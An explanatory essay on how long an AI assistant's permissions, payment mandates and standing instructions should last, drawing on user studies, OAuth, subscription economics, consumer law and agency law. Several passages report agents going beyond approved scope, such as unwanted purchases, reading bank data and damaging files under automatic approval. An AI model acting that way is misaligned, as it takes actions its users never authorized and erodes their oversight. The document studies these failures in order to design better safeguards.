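The same users reject 39% of the *plans* that Claude Code proposes, according to Hyrax, so they are still willing to say no, at least when a question is large enough to be worth thinking about. An access review might work better with 20 questions about roles and projects than with 300 about individual accounts.

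### "Allow once", "allow for this session" and "always allow"

Most agents offer some version of three answers to a permission prompt. "Allow once" requires a new decision for each action. "Allow for this session" has a lapse default, because the permission ends when the session does. That works well for an hour of programming but badly for an assistant that runs for months, because its session may never end. "Always allow" is a continuation default with no end date.

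*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission designs, finds that remembering a user's "always allow" choice is the most common way for products to reduce prompts. This approach also has the worst long-term security, because every click permanently adds to what the agent may do.

People choose automatic renewal anyway because approving each request is tiring. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee complained that permission requests defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and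 people tend to underreport carelessness.

About three-quarters of them said they look more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain higher privileges. Nearly 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, the kind of access the sales manager gave in April.

Careless approvals can have serious results. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even a careful reader could hardly have made an informed decision.

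If the manager has clicked "allow" 200 times, she may be happy with the assistant, or she may have grown tired of the requests and stopped reading them. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. If she has stopped reading, an agent that switches her to "always allow" would make permanent a permission she approved out of fatigue.

### Narrower permissions that last

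One solution is to let people give narrower lasting permissions. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces Conleash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Ordinary "always allow" buttons apply to a whole tool. Someone who uses one to let an agent search the sales folder may also be letting it search every other folder on the computer, because both searches use the same tool.

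Conleash describes each request $\varphi$ by where its data comes from, where the data goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does to it. The request goes through without a prompt only if

$$\varphi \sqsubseteq \varphi'$$

for some boundary $\varphi'$ that the user has already approved, which means that it is no broader than $\varphi'$ in any of the four respects. Say the manager lets the assistant email files from the sales folder to her team. Next week's report goes out without a prompt. Sending the same report to a customer would bring up a new one, and so would sending the team a payroll file.

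Li and colleagues tested Conleash with 16 people. In a questionnaire beforehand, 13 said they use "always allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. Each then did three tasks with ordinary prompts and three with Conleash. With ordinary prompts, they chose "always allow" in 13.3% of decisions. With Conleash, they chose a narrower lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, and permissions they had already given covered 41.9% of the agent's actions. Fifteen of the 16 preferred Conleash.

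The 13.3% is surprisingly low, given that most participants admitted to the habit. They may have been more careful than usual because a researcher was on the video call. If so, the study is better evidence of which options people like than of how they would behave when busy.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. They counted 291 times when the agents went beyond what the user had approved. Conleash flagged 278 of these, and an ordinary "always allow" would have flagged none. Li and colleagues used their own definition of going beyond approval for both the count and Conleash, so this partly tests whether Conleash follows that definition. Many of the 291 cases may also have been harmless. Still, the result shows how much an unrestricted "always allow" can let through.

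Conleash's most important limitation for renewal is that it can't express time limits such as "allow for today". It can detect that the assistant is about to email someone new, but not that the manager no longer wants the report. It protects against a permission becoming broader, but somebody still has to set an end date.

Lasting rules can also backfire. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. One group approved or denied every action. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private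 data. A third group relied on an AI model to decide which actions needed approval.

The people who had set rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% among those who decided every case, an adjusted difference of 20.1 percentage points. Permissive rules caused little of this difference. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Setting rules may have made them feel protected already, but the experiment can't show that. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

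The two studies are compatible if people find it easier to commit to a rule when they are considering a specific request. Yan's participants had to choose one rule for everything an agent might ever delete, and "ask" is a reasonable answer to that. Li's participants chose how far to extend a permission for something the agent was about to do. This suggests the assistant should offer to renew "reading and sorting mail from customers, until April" rather than "mailbox access".

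### Can a prediction count as consent?

An agent could also predict whether a user would grant permission instead of asking. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 people whether an imaginary assistant could share particular data, such as a passport number for booking a flight. They trained a system to predict each person's answers from that person's other answers and those of similar people. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time but covered only 25.9% of the requests.

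The averages don't show some bad errors. The system granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, and about 7% of its grants were unwanted. For one person whose choices varied a lot between subjects, it was right only 49% of the time.

Wu and colleagues' choice of data matters even more for consent. Participants could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no with "ask me next time". The study trained and tested the system only on the "always" and "never" answers, which made up only about 45% of the total. In the other 55%, people had explicitly asked the assistant to check with them again, and guessing their next answer, even accurately, would not respect that request.

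High accuracy at predicting people's past answers can also be useless if those answers were careless. A program that predicted "allow" for every Claude Code prompt would be right 97% of the time but would never catch a request that should be denied. Wu and colleagues found that nearly all their participants sometimes shared data that the task didn't need, so a system that learns from them will also learn their mistakes.

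Consent requires an act by the person giving it, even when her choice can be predicted perfectly. If a shop correctly predicts that the manager would buy a certain coat, it still can't charge her for it until she does something to authorize the purchase.

She can, however, authorize the assistant to act on predictions, for example by telling it to accept routine meetings whenever it is confident that she would. The authority then comes from her instruction, which has a scope and can expire, and the predictions only determine how the assistant uses it. Good human assistants work this way, and it is reasonable for meetings. The assistant should record its predicted answers separately from her real ones so that it doesn't learn from its own guesses. She should also still see some of the requests it feels sure about, because her preferences can change. Wu and colleagues give the example of someone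 she no longer trusts.

She hasn't given the assistant any such instruction about its own mailbox access. If she doesn't reply before midnight, the assistant should let the access end, even if it is 94% sure she would have said yes. She can restore it in the morning.

### What research and standards leave out

Researchers have worked more on helping agents remember things than on controlling what those memories allow them to do. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 address retrieving stored information, 72 address authority (what permits a stored item to influence an action), and 27 include a way to undo decisions based on a bad record. These counts depend on the search and classification methods, but Ding and colleagues deliberately looked for work on permissions and other controls, so the true share that addresses authority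 may be even lower. One risk they describe is a stored credential that still gives access long after the user meant it to end.

Technical standards have related gaps. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists what OAuth lacks for agents but proposes no solutions. It is a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth. In one example, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday afternoon she gets a prompt asking for permission to book parks and edit her calendar. OAuth has no standard way to tell her that the request is about the picnic, which park the assistant chose or what it costs, so the prompt could easily be a scam. The problem is worse for renewal prompts, because they may arrive six months after the original request.

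Services also have no standard way to check a later action against an earlier approval, such as a booking on Tuesday against the $30 limit Alice agreed to on Monday. Chen and colleagues cite a second draft that sets out what a solution would need but doesn't propose one. OAuth permissions don't include conditions such as "only on weekdays at 7 a.m.", so each developer has to build those separately.

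OAuth's standard revocation method works on one token at a time. If Alice cancels the picnic, she can't use this method to withdraw all the assistant's picnic permissions at once while leaving its other work alone. Unless the developer has recorded which tokens belong to which task, the assistant may keep renewing its permission to book parks long after Saturday.

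## Should an agent keep paying a recurring charge?

The design program's vendor can charge the manager $40 tomorrow without the assistant's help. She gave the vendor her card number in the spring, and the vendor has started every payment since. An agent that "keeps paying" for a subscription is usually just letting the charges continue, so it has to decide when to step in.

### Who authorizes each payment

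The customer gives the merchant a *mandate*, which is permission to charge her card or bank account repeatedly on stated terms. Each month the merchant sends her bank a charge marked as recurring, and the bank approves or declines it.

The bank's checks are strictest at the start. In Europe, a customer who sets up a subscription normally has to prove her identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to her phone, but she doesn't have to do it again for later payments. For those, the bank checks that the card is valid, that there is enough money and that the charge doesn't look like fraud. An approved charge, like a refreshed token, shows that the mandate still works, but not that anyone still wants the program.

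Stopping the payment also isn't the same as ending the subscription. The mandate lets the vendor take the money, but the contract obliges the manager to pay it. If the assistant blocks the card without cancelling the contract, she may still owe the $40.

Regulators call a sale that continues by default a *negative option*. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) says sellers use it because some subscribers would forget to reconfirm if asked every month, and others would reconsider.

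### How long people pay for things they don't want

Someone who stays subscribed may value the service or may have forgotten about it, and the payments look the same either way. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, distinguish the two cases by looking at what happens when a bank replaces a customer's card. The customer usually has to give the merchant the new details, so a subscription that would have continued by default now ends unless she acts.

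Researchers used records from a large US card network for ten popular services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. Their final sample had 635,021 subscriptions whose card was replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. The share of people still subscribed fell by about 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, and by about 8 points a month in the two months around a card replacement.

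Some of these people could have moved the subscription to another card while they waited for the new one. But their spending on groceries and gas soon returned to its old level on the new card, so they hadn't generally switched cards.

Forcing people to choose can also lead to mistakes. Some people who wanted the service may not have bothered to enter their new card number. About 20% of accounts that lapsed for two months or more came back during the 25-month study, but this figure includes lapses that didn't follow a card replacement.

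Einav and colleagues therefore fitted two models to the data. In one, subscribers forget about the subscription and reconsider it in only 18% of months on average, or about once every five and a half months. In the other, they pay attention but find any change a nuisance. Inertia raises the sellers' revenue by 87% on average in the first model and by 120% in the second. Requiring an active choice every six months would remove a little less than half of the extra revenue in either model. Both models treat the set of original subscribers as fixed and assume that they didn't anticipate their own inertia.

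The data can't show which model is more accurate. Ericson's *When Consumers Do Not Make an Active Decision* explains why this matters for choosing a default. Forgetting and effort both keep people subscribed when renewal is automatic, but they lead to different behavior when it isn't. An agent can reduce both problems by keeping track of every subscription and filling in the forms.

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested whether people anticipate their own inertia. In 2018, a large European newspaper showed trial offers to about 1.39 million readers who had reached its paywall. Some readers were offered a trial that became a paid subscription unless they canceled, and others were offered one that ended automatically. The experiment also varied the trial's length (two or four weeks) and price (free or €0.99). The regular price was eventually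 €34.99 a month.

When the trial renewed automatically, 35% fewer readers took out any subscription during the trial period. Those who did tended to stay, so for several months afterwards the automatic-renewal group was subscribed on more days. But more than half of those who stayed on didn't visit the site in the two weeks after their trial. After about a year, the difference in days subscribed reversed, and over the whole study 23% fewer readers in the automatic-renewal group ever subscribed.

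Miller and colleagues estimate that someone who would rather cancel a subscription has an 85% chance each month of not doing so. At that rate, cancelling takes almost seven months on average, and 14% of those who want to cancel are still paying after a year. The study covered a newspaper whose subscribers had to phone, write or use a contact page to cancel, so that monthly chance may be lower for services that are easier to leave. Fewer than one in 200 of the readers studied ever subscribed, so the study also provides little evidence about people who love their newspaper.

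We can use the 85% figure to calculate how strongly a continued payment indicates that a user wants a subscription. If people who want a subscription never cancel it, one more month of payment has a strength of 1 divided by 0.85, or about 1.2. Four months have a strength of about 1.9, compared with 9.5 for the careful reviewer in the earlier example. An agent that concludes a user must want a subscription because she has paid for months is relying on very weak evidence.

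Most of the people prone to inertia in the newspaper experiment knew it, according to the estimates, and many turned down a trial they might have enjoyed because they didn't trust themselves to cancel. They could accept such trials if an agent reliably asked them, before each one ended, whether to keep the subscription. If the agent let every charge through instead, they would face the same risk while believing they were protected from it.

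The UK has about 155 million active subscriptions, and people spend an estimated £1.6 billion a year on unwanted ones, which average £14 a month each, according to Mann (2026), in *UK PM plans end to ‘subscription traps’*. Those figures imply that about 9.5 million subscriptions, or 6% of the total, are unwanted, so an agent that questioned every renewal would mostly question subscriptions people want.

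### When a missed payment is worse

Christopher Mufarrige, who directs consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), lists "uninterrupted service" among the benefits of automatic renewal, as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule*. An interruption is a minor annoyance with a streaming service, but it is the main thing to avoid with some other payments.

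Suppose the manager's team keeps its files with a storage company for $15 a month. The company deletes the files if payments stop, and replacing them would cost $3,000. In the earlier formula, $a$ is the $15 wasted if nobody needs the storage and $b$ is the $3,000 lost if somebody does, so continuing is the better bet whenever

$$p > \frac{15}{15 + 3000} \approx 0.005.$$

The assistant should keep paying even if it is 99% sure that the files are useless. For the design program, a wrong charge wastes $40, while restarting a wrongly canceled subscription might take $5 worth of someone's time, so the assistant should be about 89% sure that somebody wants the program before it favors paying for another month.

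Rent and utilities are more like the storage, because missed payments can lead to eviction or disconnection, though usually after warnings. Home insurance is worth keeping even though a month without it will probably cost the owner nothing and the average loss from a gap may well be less than the premium. People buy insurance because they couldn't bear the rare large loss, so comparing average costs gives the wrong answer. A gap can also breach the terms of a mortgage.

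These payments still need an occasional check. If the manager moved in August, she may still be paying for electricity in her old apartment, and she shouldn't continue just because electricity is essential. The assistant should check whether she still lives at the address on the account. It should keep paying while it checks, because she can often recover an overpayment but can't recover deleted files.

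Replacing a card is a good test of whether an agent treats these cases differently. The agent could give the new number to every merchant at once. That would keep the insurance and storage from lapsing, but it would also remove one of the few occasions when people reconsider their other subscriptions. The agent would do better to update the essential payments immediately and show the manager a list of the rest.

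### What the law requires

US federal law concentrates on how a subscription starts and ends. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers to disclose the important terms before taking the customer's payment details, get her express informed consent before charging her, and give her a simple way to stop the charges. These duties don't include a reminder before each renewal or fresh consent when the price goes up. For debits from a US bank account, a separate rule generally requires ten days' notice if the amount changes.

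In October 2024 the FTC adopted its "click to cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make canceling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on July 8, 2025, days before businesses had to comply, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's economic effects. The court didn't decide whether the rule was a good idea.

That leaves a rule from 1973, which covers only plans like book clubs that announce each shipment and send it unless the customer declines. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a notice that restarted the rulemaking in March, cites a 2024 staff estimate that the 1973 rule applied to just 25 sellers. The comment period ended on April 13, and a new rule is probably years away, according to ZwillGen's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). Some states have stricter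 laws, and New York City adopted its own click-to-cancel rules in July, according to Bode's *click to cancel* (2026).

The UK will soon require businesses to send regular reminders and make it easier to leave a recurring contract. Customers will also get 14 days to change their minds after a trial turns into a paid contract, or after a contract renews for 12 months or longer. The government expects the measures to benefit consumers by £400 million a year, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2026).

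*The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* (2026) have a start date of January 1, 2027, but in early December they were still a draft awaiting Parliament's approval. They apply only to contracts made from that date, so the forgotten subscriptions people already have will get no new protection. The draft guidance also leaves out utilities, insurance, telecoms and medical prescriptions, according to Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*. These are roughly the payments that do the most harm when interrupted, though the government may have left them to other regulators. The regulations don't cover business contracts either, so they wouldn't entitle even a British sales manager to a reminder about her team's design program.

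Under the Reserve Bank of India's rules for recurring card payments, in force since October 2021, the card issuer must tell the customer at least 24 hours before each debit who will charge her and how much. She can then refuse that payment or cancel the whole mandate. She authenticates herself when she sets up the mandate, and if the amount can vary, she also sets a maximum. Later payments of up to 15,000 rupees go through without another check. The limit is 100,000 rupees for a few kinds of payment, including insurance premiums.

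The maximum seems more useful than the notice, because a customer who gets a dozen notices a month will probably stop reading them, while a maximum has no effect until the price exceeds it.

Card networks also have rules. Visa requires merchants that offer free trials to send a cancellation link at least seven days before the first paid charge, and Mastercard requires a receipt with cancellation instructions after every billing, as Rijo explains.

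Nearly all these protections depend on a person reading the message. If the manager's assistant sorts her inbox and files a renewal notice under "promotions", she may never see it, even though the vendor has done everything the law requires. An agent with access to someone's mail should always pass on notices of renewals and price changes.

### Payment mandates for agents

An ordinary subscription leaves little record of what the customer meant to allow. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, is meant to fix this for purchases made by agents. Its *mandates*, in a more technical sense of the word, are digital documents that the user signs cryptographically, so that anyone can later check who signed them and whether they have been altered.

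When the user is present, the agent puts together an order, the merchant confirms the items and price, and the user signs that exact order, which is called the Cart Mandate. When the user will be absent, she signs an Intent Mandate beforehand that describes what the agent may buy and under what conditions, such as a price limit, a choice of merchants and an expiry time. The agent can then complete a purchase that meets those conditions without her. The Payment Mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

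Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes in April 2025, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Both replace the card number with a token tied to the agent, and the cardholder can limit how the token is used. A stolen token should be much less useful than a stolen card number.

These systems are good at determining whether an agent exceeded its instructions. If the manager signed a mandate for a program at up to $40 a month until the end of the year, a $45 charge in October and a $40 charge in January are both outside it. But the signature can't show that the reason for paying still holds.

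An agent's permission to buy a subscription can also expire while the charges continue. An agent could sign up under an Intent Mandate that expires the next day, and the vendor could then charge the stored card every month unless the mandate's limits also apply to those later charges. The first version of Google's protocol left standard procedures for subscriptions to a later release. Until limits on later charges are common, an agent that buys a subscription should record an end date or a maximum price itself and check each charge against it.

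### A $10 subscription that rises to $14

Say the manager signed up in spring for a Portuguese course at $10 a month, before a vacation in Lisbon. She last opened it in June. In October the vendor writes that the price will rise to $14 on November 1. Keeping the course at the new price would cost her $168 a year.

The assistant can gather the facts on its own, since doing so doesn't commit her to anything. It should check whether anyone else in her family uses the account, and whether she might be playing downloaded lessons that don't show up as visits. It should also find the last day to cancel, what she would lose by canceling, and whether she could pause the course or rejoin later at the same price. It can then prepare the cancellation, which would take effect only if she confirms it with one tap.

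The agent should tell the manager the new price, the date it starts and when she last used the course, even if it thinks she should keep the course. It should then ask whether to continue at $14. The vendor's terms probably allow a price rise with notice, so the vendor may well be entitled to the money. But the manager approved only $10, so continuing at $14 needs a new grant from her. A short message is enough: "Your Portuguese course goes from $10 to $14 on November 1. You last opened it in June. Cancel, pause or keep?"

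A rough calculation shows why asking makes sense. Start with the UK figure, under which 94% of subscriptions are wanted. Suppose that 2% of wanted subscriptions go unused for four months, compared with 60% of unwanted ones. The probability that she still wants the course is then

$$\frac{0.94 \times 0.02}{0.94 \times 0.02 + 0.06 \times 0.60} \approx 0.34.$$

The 2% and the 60% are guesses, but they illustrate how a subscription that was very probably wanted can become probably unwanted after four months without use. If she would pay $5 to avoid the trouble of rejoining, another month at $14 is worth it only if the probability that she still wants the course is above 74%, so the assistant should recommend canceling. There is still about a one in three chance that she wants it, perhaps because she has booked another trip, and she can tell the assistant in a few seconds.

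She may not answer before November 1. If the assistant sends the payments itself, it should hold this one, because nobody has approved $14. If the vendor takes the money automatically, stopping it means canceling the contract, and she hasn't given the assistant permission for that. In that case, it should let one charge through, tell her, and ask again before December. This would be omission bias if the assistant had authority to do either, but it doesn't, so it accepts a probable loss of $14 to leave the decision to her.

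Her silence after the price rise would also be weak evidence that she wants to keep paying. A few of the services that Einav and colleagues studied raised a monthly price by $1 or $2, and the effect on cancellations was negligible. Some customers must have thought the service was still worth the money, but many probably didn't notice.

The manager could avoid most of these questions by giving one instruction, such as "cancel anything under $20 a month that nobody has used for three months, if I can restart it at the same price, and tell me afterwards." The assistant could then cancel the course without asking her if she could rejoin at $14. If she would lose an existing-customer discount by leaving, the assistant would have to ask first.

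The right response changes with the facts, even when the charge looks similar.

| Charge | What the agent should do | If she doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Course at $10, used last week | Let it renew and list it in a monthly summary | No answer needed |
| Course at $10, unused for four months | Report the lack of use and ask whether to cancel | Let one charge through and ask again |
| Course used every week, rising to $14 | Ask, unless she has set a limit that covers $14 | Let one charge through and ask again |
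| Home insurance, rising by 40% | Ask early, with quotes from other insurers | Let it renew, then ask about switching |

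## How long does a standing instruction to an agent last?

An instruction such as "cancel anything under $20 a month that nobody has used for three months" has no end date. If the manager gives it this October, the assistant may still be acting on it in two years, after she has forgotten about it. People who employ human agents have long had this problem, and the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, has fairly detailed rules about when an old instruction stops applying.

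### When authority ends

The usual American summary of those rules is in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, so its summary isn't a statute, but US courts often follow it. The summary applies to an AI assistant only by analogy. Wu points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026) that agency law treats a program as an instrument of the person using it, because a program can't hold rights or duties. The analogy is still useful because the assistant and a human agent both act on wishes that someone expressed earlier.

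An agent has *actual authority* to take an action if, "at the time of taking action", it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it to take that action. So the manager's instruction in April supports sending the weekly report in October only if it is still a good reason to think that she wants the report sent. In most weeks it is, because nothing relevant has happened.

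Under sections 3.06 to 3.10, actual authority can end in these ways:

- the principal or the agent dies, or a company in either role ceases to exist
- the principal loses the capacity to make the decision
- the two of them agreed on an end
- circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree
- the principal revokes the authority, or the agent gives it up
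- a statute ends it

The rules set no fixed term for a standing instruction, so age alone doesn't end it, although a long silence could be one of the circumstances that matter. The parties can also agree on when it ends, for example by including an expiry time in an agent's payment mandate.

Some of these events take effect only when the agent has notice of them. If the manager tells a colleague that she is tired of the weekly report, and nobody tells the assistant, she hasn't revoked anything. Even if she died, the assistant would keep its authority until it had notice of her death.

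The rule about changed circumstances in section 3.09 is the most useful one for old instructions. Authority ends when the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent", even if the principal hasn't changed her mind or thought about the matter. Suppose the manager told the assistant in spring to keep her team's software paid for, and her designer left in August. She may not have thought about the design program since then, but she would obviously say no if asked whether to renew it.

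The word "should" makes the test objective. An agent loses its authority if it misses something obvious, and still has it if it stops because of an unreasonable guess. What counts as obvious depends on what the agent can see. An assistant that handles only payments might reasonably know nothing about the designer. One that also sorts the manager's mail probably received the announcement, so its continued payments would be hard to justify.

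Sections 2.01 and 3.09 also leave a gap. Under section 2.01, the agent needs a reasonable belief that the principal wants the action, while for its authority to end under section 3.09, it needs good grounds to conclude that she doesn't. An assistant that thinks she is as likely to want the action as not meets neither test. A human agent would phone the principal, and an assistant can usually check with her even more easily.

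### Why other people may still rely on it

Say the manager wrote to the design company in spring that her assistant handled the account. In September she told the assistant to buy nothing more from the company. In October a fault made the assistant order a one-year plan. The assistant had no actual authority to place the order, but the manager may have to pay for it.

The reason is *apparent authority*, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone acts for the principal and the belief traces back to something the principal did, in this case her letter. Under section 3.11, ending the assistant's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the company can no longer reasonably believe that the assistant acts for her.

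This is hard on the manager, but the alternative would be harder on the company, which could not have known what she told the assistant in September. She could have prevented the problem by sending the company a second letter. To end an agent's authority completely, a principal therefore has to tell both the agent and the people she sent it to deal with.

The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western US, explains that apparent authority can never arise solely from what the alleged agent does. So if an unknown program writes to the design company claiming to represent the manager, that claim doesn't give it apparent authority unless she has said or done something to support it. It's less clear how the rule applies when the only sign of her approval is a working login or a stored card, which she supplied but may have meant for something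 else.

The assistant still may not rely on appearances, because an agent has a duty to stay within its actual authority even when others would accept more. If the company takes the order, that shows only that the company still believes the assistant is authorized.

### Does an agent inherit its user's permission?

The online services an agent visits also have an interest in who authorized it. Amazon wanted to keep Perplexity's browser assistant, which can shop for users, off its site. US law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, relying on an older case in which users' consent wasn't enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own consent.

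An appeals court vacated the order in August, reasoning that the assistant runs in a browser on the user's own computer, so the user is the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help. The court left open what happens when an agent runs on its provider's servers, as more and more agents do.

Wu thinks the location of the software is a poor test and proposes asking whom the agent was acting for. If the agent follows its user's directions, courts should presume that its provider inherits the user's authorization. The platform can defeat the presumption by showing that a particular access served the provider's own ends. For example, the provider inherits the manager's permission when the agent opens her Amazon account to reorder printer paper, but not when the provider uses the same session to collect prices for a product of its own.

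Wu gives three arguments for this. An account holder's rights extend to the agents she uses. Someone who has the right to access a site doesn't lose it by choosing a tool the site's owner dislikes. And criminal law should give fair warning, which it wouldn't if buying printer paper could be a federal crime depending on which machine ran the software.

The second argument draws on *Van Buren*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about a police sergeant who searched a license plate database for money. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and the department's policy restricted only his purpose. That holding is in tension with Wu's own limit, under which the provider's authorization depends on its purpose. The two can be reconciled because the sergeant had his own right to use the database, while the provider has only the access a user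 lends it. But the limit then has to rest on agency law, under which borrowed authority covers only the purpose for which it was lent.

Wu's argument is about whose permission counts, but it also implies limits on how long permission lasts. An inherited permission can't outlast the original, so if the manager leaves her company and loses access to her mailbox, the assistant's permission to use it ends too. And if the authority covers only what her purpose needs, it should end when the purpose does.

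The difficulty is that the platform has to rebut the presumption. Wu answers a similar worry by noting that the provider's requests reach the platform's servers, where the platform can examine them. That may expose a provider's side project, but it won't expose an outdated errand. An agent that buys printer paper for an office that closed in June sends the same requests as it did in May. The presumption seems right as a defense against a hacking charge, but it is a bad rule for the agent itself to follow, because a platform's inability to prove that an instruction is out of date isn't evidence that it's current.

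### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions well enough to use judgment where their instructions don't cover the situation. This includes situations where the reason for a clear instruction no longer applies, because the person who gave it had different facts in mind.

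The revised Spec has a new subsection on context, which explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This is close to the reasonable belief standard in agency law. An assistant that treats a stored memory of an approval as evidence of what the manager wants can weigh it against newer evidence, instead of assuming the approval still holds.

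Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new Model Spec with the old one. Models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and check when they think the person might not endorse it on reflection. They may point out overlooked consequences, but they shouldn't treat a prediction of what someone will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

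This is compatible with section 3.09, under which a well-founded prediction that the principal would say no is enough to end the agent's authority. The manager still decides if the assistant stops and asks her, but not if it keeps its mailbox access because it predicted a yes.

In March, before the revision, OpenAI said that models working as agents have to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The October version lets users override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects, as Mowshowitz notes with some regret. If the manager told her assistant in April not to bother her with side effects, she may not have foreseen that she was giving up one way she might learn, in October, that her long-running instruction had gone wrong.

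According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", or approve a whole plan in advance and interrupt it later. In training, Anthropic puts its model Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Anthropic also quotes its constitution, which guides this training, as favoring "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed".

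The training seems to have had some effect. On complex tasks, Claude checks in with users about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. But an outdated instruction may be simple and clear. "Send the report every week" is as clear in October as it was in April, so a model that has learned to pause over unclear tasks might keep sending the report without checking in. Anthropic doesn't explain in the post when an "always allow" setting should expire, or how long approval of a plan lasts if the work takes weeks.

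Published norms are also only aims. OpenAI concedes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's German news report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle many of the Spec's new examples, so the examples teach little about difficult cases.

### Instructions meant to survive a change of mind

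So far, an old instruction has mattered only as evidence of what the principal wants now. But some instructions are meant to hold even if the principal's wishes change. Suppose that in January the manager tells her assistant to move $200 a month into savings until December, "and don't let me stop, even if I ask". In June she asks to stop. Her current wish is clear, but she gave the January instruction to protect herself from acting on it.

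People call such an arrangement a *Ulysses contract*, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The crew were right to ignore his shouts to be untied. An assistant has less justification for ignoring a later order, because under section 3.10 a principal can revoke an agent's authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. If the assistant transfers another $200 after she has told it to stop, it acts without authority.

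The American Law Institute makes an exception for a *power given as security*, which protects someone other than the person who gave it. A borrower may give a lender the power to sell some shares if the loan goes unpaid, and can't cancel that power just because repaying has become inconvenient, since the lender gave up something in return. The exception doesn't cover the manager's promise to herself, because nobody gave up anything for it. If she wants a limit she can't cancel at will, she should put the money in an account whose terms restrict withdrawals, where the bank has its own contract with her.

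An advance directive sets out what medical treatment someone would want if they could no longer decide. It differs from other standing instructions because the person may be unable to reconsider, which leaves their earlier decision as the best guide available. Ordinary authority ends when the agent has notice that the principal has permanently lost capacity, but that is when a directive is supposed to take effect. Section 3.08 therefore lets a written document create authority that begins when the principal loses capacity or continues despite the loss.

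An advance directive can still be a troubling guide. Suppose a woman wrote, while healthy, that she would refuse antibiotics if she developed severe dementia. She now has severe dementia and pneumonia, but until last week she seemed to enjoy every day. One can argue that her lifelong values should govern, or that she now has interests her younger self didn't understand. An assistant that stores the document should get it quickly to her doctors and to the person she chose to decide for her, but it shouldn't settle that argument. The same goes for someone with bipolar disorder who asks in advance to be treated during a manic episode, even if she objects at the time. Clinicians should decide whether she has capacity at that moment, because they can examine her.

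### Changed circumstances or temptation?

The savings plan is a better case for an assistant, since the stakes are lower and the manager can still speak for herself. Her request to stop would sound the same whether she had lost her job or wanted to buy a sofa.

It helps to ask whether she had this situation in mind when she gave the instruction. She set up the plan because she knew she would see nice sofas, so wanting one is no reason to drop it. She probably wasn't thinking of unemployment. The assistant can also look for a fact that doesn't depend on her wanting the money, such as a salary that failed to arrive. Her explanation is weaker evidence, because people who are tempted are good at finding reasons to give in.

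Time helps too, as a wish for a sofa often passes and a job loss doesn't. Suppose that 30% of requests to stop follow a real change of circumstances and the rest are temptation. After a week, 90% of people with a real reason would repeat the request, against 20% of the others. The probability that a repeated request reflects a real change is then

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.20} \approx 0.66.$$

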